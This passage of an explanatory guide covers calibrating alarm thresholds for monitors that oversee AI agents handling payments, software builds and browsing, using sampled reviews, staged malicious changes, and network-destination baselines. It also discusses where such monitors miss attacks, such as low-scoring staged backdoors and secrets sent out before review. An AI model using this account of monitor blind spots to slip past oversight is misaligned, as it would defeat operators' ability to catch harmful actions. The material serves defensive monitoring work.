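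The live agent raises 34 alarms a day instead of the expected 20, because it retries failed transfers and misreads some scanned bills. Of the 34 alarms, 17 are for large payments or new payees. Reviewers can handle 17 holds a day, so the operator doesn't change the threshold until the log includes the end of the month.

After 20 working days, the operator raises the threshold to 79, which would have produced 20 alarms and ten holds a day. This frees reviewers to test payments that score below the threshold. The evidence for the change is still weak. Scores between 74 and 79 led to seven holds a day, or 140 in total, all of them false alarms. By the rule of three, up to 2.1% of such payments could still be thefts, which is above the 0.32% at which a $16 hold that prevents a $5,000 loss breaks even.

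Showing that the rate is below 0.32% takes about 940 reviewed payments with no theft. The operator therefore treats the threshold of 79 as provisional. Reviewers keep reading all seven daily payments that score between 74 and 79 and are either large or go to a new payee. They hold each payment during the review, since the delay costs only $1. If they find no theft, they will have enough evidence after about 115 more working days and can stop. If they find one in the first 300 reviews, including the 140 already done, the estimated rate is about 0.33% or higher, and the operator should return the threshold to 74.

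Below-the-line testing was much faster at U.S. Bank because so many of the sampled transactions were suspicious. If 10 of 20 sampled transactions are suspicious, the 95% confidence interval for the suspicious share is 27% to 73%, so 20 transactions are enough to show that the threshold is too high.

### The build-pipeline agent

The third company's agent fixes failed builds and updates software packages. The alarm unit is a run, meaning one proposed change and the automated jobs it starts. An alarm blocks the change until a second engineer has read it.

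On the first day, nothing the agent proposes goes into the product. Two reviewers read 59 runs chosen at random from the day's 400, which takes nearly 15 hours, and find them all harmless. The highest score among them is 79. Using that score as the threshold certifies a false alarm rate of at most 5%, or 20 false alarms a day. On average, a threshold chosen this way produces about seven a day.

They then read 24 more random runs a day for ten working days. By then they have reviewed 299 in total, all harmless, and can certify a 1% limit on false alarms, or four a day. They read every sampled run, not just the highest-scoring ones, to find bad habits that the monitor scores as normal. If the agent makes the same package update in 40 projects, those 40 runs count as one.

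With 299 runs, the operator can certify the 1% limit by setting the threshold at the highest score, 86, or the 5% limit by setting it at the ninth-highest, 61. To decide, they stage 20 malicious changes, such as a hidden download in an install script. The monitor catches 8 of them at a threshold of 86 and 15 at 61. At 61, it also raises an average of about 12 false alarms a day, which take three hours to review.

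The operator lowers the threshold from 79 to 61 because a false alarm delays a change by a few hours at most, while a backdoor could reach every customer in the next release. The operator would raise it again if engineers began approving blocked changes without reading them, or if reviews took more than the five hours a day that 20 false alarms require.

### False alarms from package scanners

Scanners that search public software registries for malicious packages face a similar problem. An install script that downloads and runs a program may be an attack or the normal way to set up a tool. In *Cutting the Gordian Knot*, Guo, Liu and colleagues put the false alarm rates of existing scanners for PyPI, the main Python package registry, at 15% to 30%. They attribute this to simple rules that can't distinguish harmless from malicious uses of the same function.

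Researchers at the software security company Chainguard measured false alarm rates between 15% and 97% for malware scanners. The rates rose when the scanners checked all the code in a package instead of only the setup file, probably because many rules describe behavior that is unusual during installation but normal elsewhere. The problem looks worse when counting alerts instead of packages, since the noisiest harmless packages had 145,799 alerts. Stricter rules missed a lot of malware.

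The next table converts these rates to the build-pipeline agent's 400 runs a day.

| False alarm rate | Where the rate comes from | False alarms at 400 runs a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | Upper end in Guo and colleagues | 120 a day |
| 15% | Lower end in Guo and colleagues | 60 a day |
| 5% | Limit certified by 59 runs | 20 a day |
| 1% | Limit certified by 299 runs | 4 a day |
| 0.01% | Target for a registry scanner | 1 every 25 days |

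The last row comes from a Dark Reading interview with Newman, one of the researchers. PyPI gets 20,000 new releases a week, and even 200 alerts (1%) would be a lot for its administrators to investigate. Newman estimated that a useful scanner would need a false alarm rate of around 0.01%, even if it missed some malware. The build-pipeline operator doesn't need a rate that low because a colleague has to review only a few blocked changes a day. Certifying a 0.01% rate would take almost 30,000 harmless runs, or 75 days of the agent's work.

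The scanners' rates don't transfer directly, because registries receive whole packages from strangers, while the agent proposes small changes to familiar code. But the finding about setup files suggests an easy improvement. The operator can apply the rules about downloads and hidden commands only to files that run during installation or a build, where such behavior is less common. This changes the monitor, so the operator would then have to recalibrate it. The operator should also expect false alarms when engineers make vague requests, as in the DevOps test of Claude Code's permission check, and from any rules written for human attackers, which Sophos saw blocking ordinary coding agents.

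### Learning a pipeline's normal network activity

Build jobs tend to contact the same servers every time, so a monitor can learn the list and raise an alarm at anything new. StepSecurity sells a tool that does this for each job and, by default, starts looking for anomalies after 100 runs. It marks a job unstable if a new destination joined its baseline within the last 50 runs, and stable otherwise. For another platform, StepSecurity's *Baseline* gives 40 runs instead of 50. Customers can choose any minimum from 1 to 1,000 runs, or use a number of days, so these numbers are product settings and not statistical guarantees.

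A streak of 50 quiet runs is weak evidence that a job will stay quiet. A job with a 5% chance of contacting a new destination in each run will still have such a streak after about 240 runs on average, and the tool will then mark it as stable. To estimate the false alarm rate, the operator would have to count new destinations over a period fixed in advance.

The learning time also depends on how the 400 daily runs are spread across jobs. If 40 jobs each run ten times a day, they all reach 100 runs in ten days. A release job that runs once a week takes almost two years, and it may be the one with access to the signing keys. The operator can write the release job's list of permitted destinations by hand, since the job should contact only a few servers.

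Alarms about new destinations often come in bursts. On November 8, 2024, StepSecurity's tool began raising alarms for several customers at once because their jobs had contacted api.ipify.org, which was not in any of the affected baselines. In another case, GitHub moved its release downloads to a new domain, so benign jobs began contacting an unfamiliar destination. If that happened to the build-pipeline agent, all 400 runs in a day could raise an alarm. The operator should group alarms by destination so that reviewers investigate the new domain once. A limit of 20 false alarms a day is based on ordinary days like those in the calibration set, so it doesn't cover these bursts.

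A new destination can also be a sign of a real attack. In the compromise of tj-actions, a component that many GitHub pipelines used, the malicious code came from gist.githubusercontent.com, and StepSecurity credits the learned baseline with catching it. The company doesn't publish how many false alarms the tool raises for each real one. The first sign was the same in its harmless and malicious examples. The operator shouldn't automatically approve a destination because many jobs contacted it at once, since an attack on a shared component would look like that too.

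### Undoing actions, late labels and repetition

| | Browser agent | Payments agent | Build-pipeline agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the operator can undo | A form the agent hasn't submitted | A payment the agent hasn't sent, and some payments to known suppliers | A change that nobody has released |
| What they can't undo | Data sent to an attacker | A transfer to a thief | Secrets sent out by a build job |
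| When they learn that a run was harmful | Usually the same day, by reading the page | Often weeks later | The same day for a disabled test, perhaps months for a hidden backdoor |
| How much benign activity repeats | Little | Mostly, except for new payees | A great deal |

The build-pipeline agent can tolerate a low threshold for its proposed changes because most mistakes there only cause a delay. Mistakes about its network connections can do more harm. A job can send a secret key to an attacker before anyone reads the alarm, and the company then has to replace the key. The tool therefore has to block unknown destinations automatically in jobs that can read secrets, while an alarm about a code change can wait for an engineer. The browser agent needs the same distinction between reading a page and sending data.

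Late labels affect the payments agent most. At the end of the first month, the log contains 40,000 payments, about four of them thefts. If suppliers take up to 45 days to report a missing payment, the operator may not yet know about any thefts that the monitor missed. Leaving them in the log hardly affects the threshold, because the 1% line lies at the 400th-highest score, and removing four payments moves it by at most four places.

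The detection rate takes longer to estimate. In 90 working days the operator can expect 18 thefts, and must then wait another 45 days for the last reports. If the monitor caught 14 of the 18, the estimated detection rate is 78%, with a 95% confidence interval from 52% to 94%. Nearly six months after launch, the operator would still not know whether the assumed 80% was right. Staging thefts gives an estimate sooner, but only for the kinds of theft that someone thought to stage.

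An operator can estimate how much benign activity is still missing from a log with a method based on work by Good and Turing. The operator counts the things that appear in exactly one run and divides by the number of runs to get the expected number of new things in the next run. If 8 network destinations each appear in only one of the build-pipeline agent's 400 runs, the next run will contact about 0.02 new destinations on average, so a baseline of destinations is nearly complete after a day. If 300 websites each appear in only one of the browser agent's 500 runs, the next run will open about 0.6 new websites on average. A monitor that raised an alarm at every unfamiliar site would keep raising false alarms, so the browser monitor has to judge what a page contains.

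The payments agent falls between the browser agent and the build-pipeline agent. Most of its payments go to suppliers it has paid many times, and a few weeks of logs are enough to establish what those payments normally look like. New payees are a small share of the work, so the operator has few harmless examples of them, but most thefts will go to new payees. The operator can get more examples by staging payments to new payees and from the daily reviews of payments that score below the alarm threshold.
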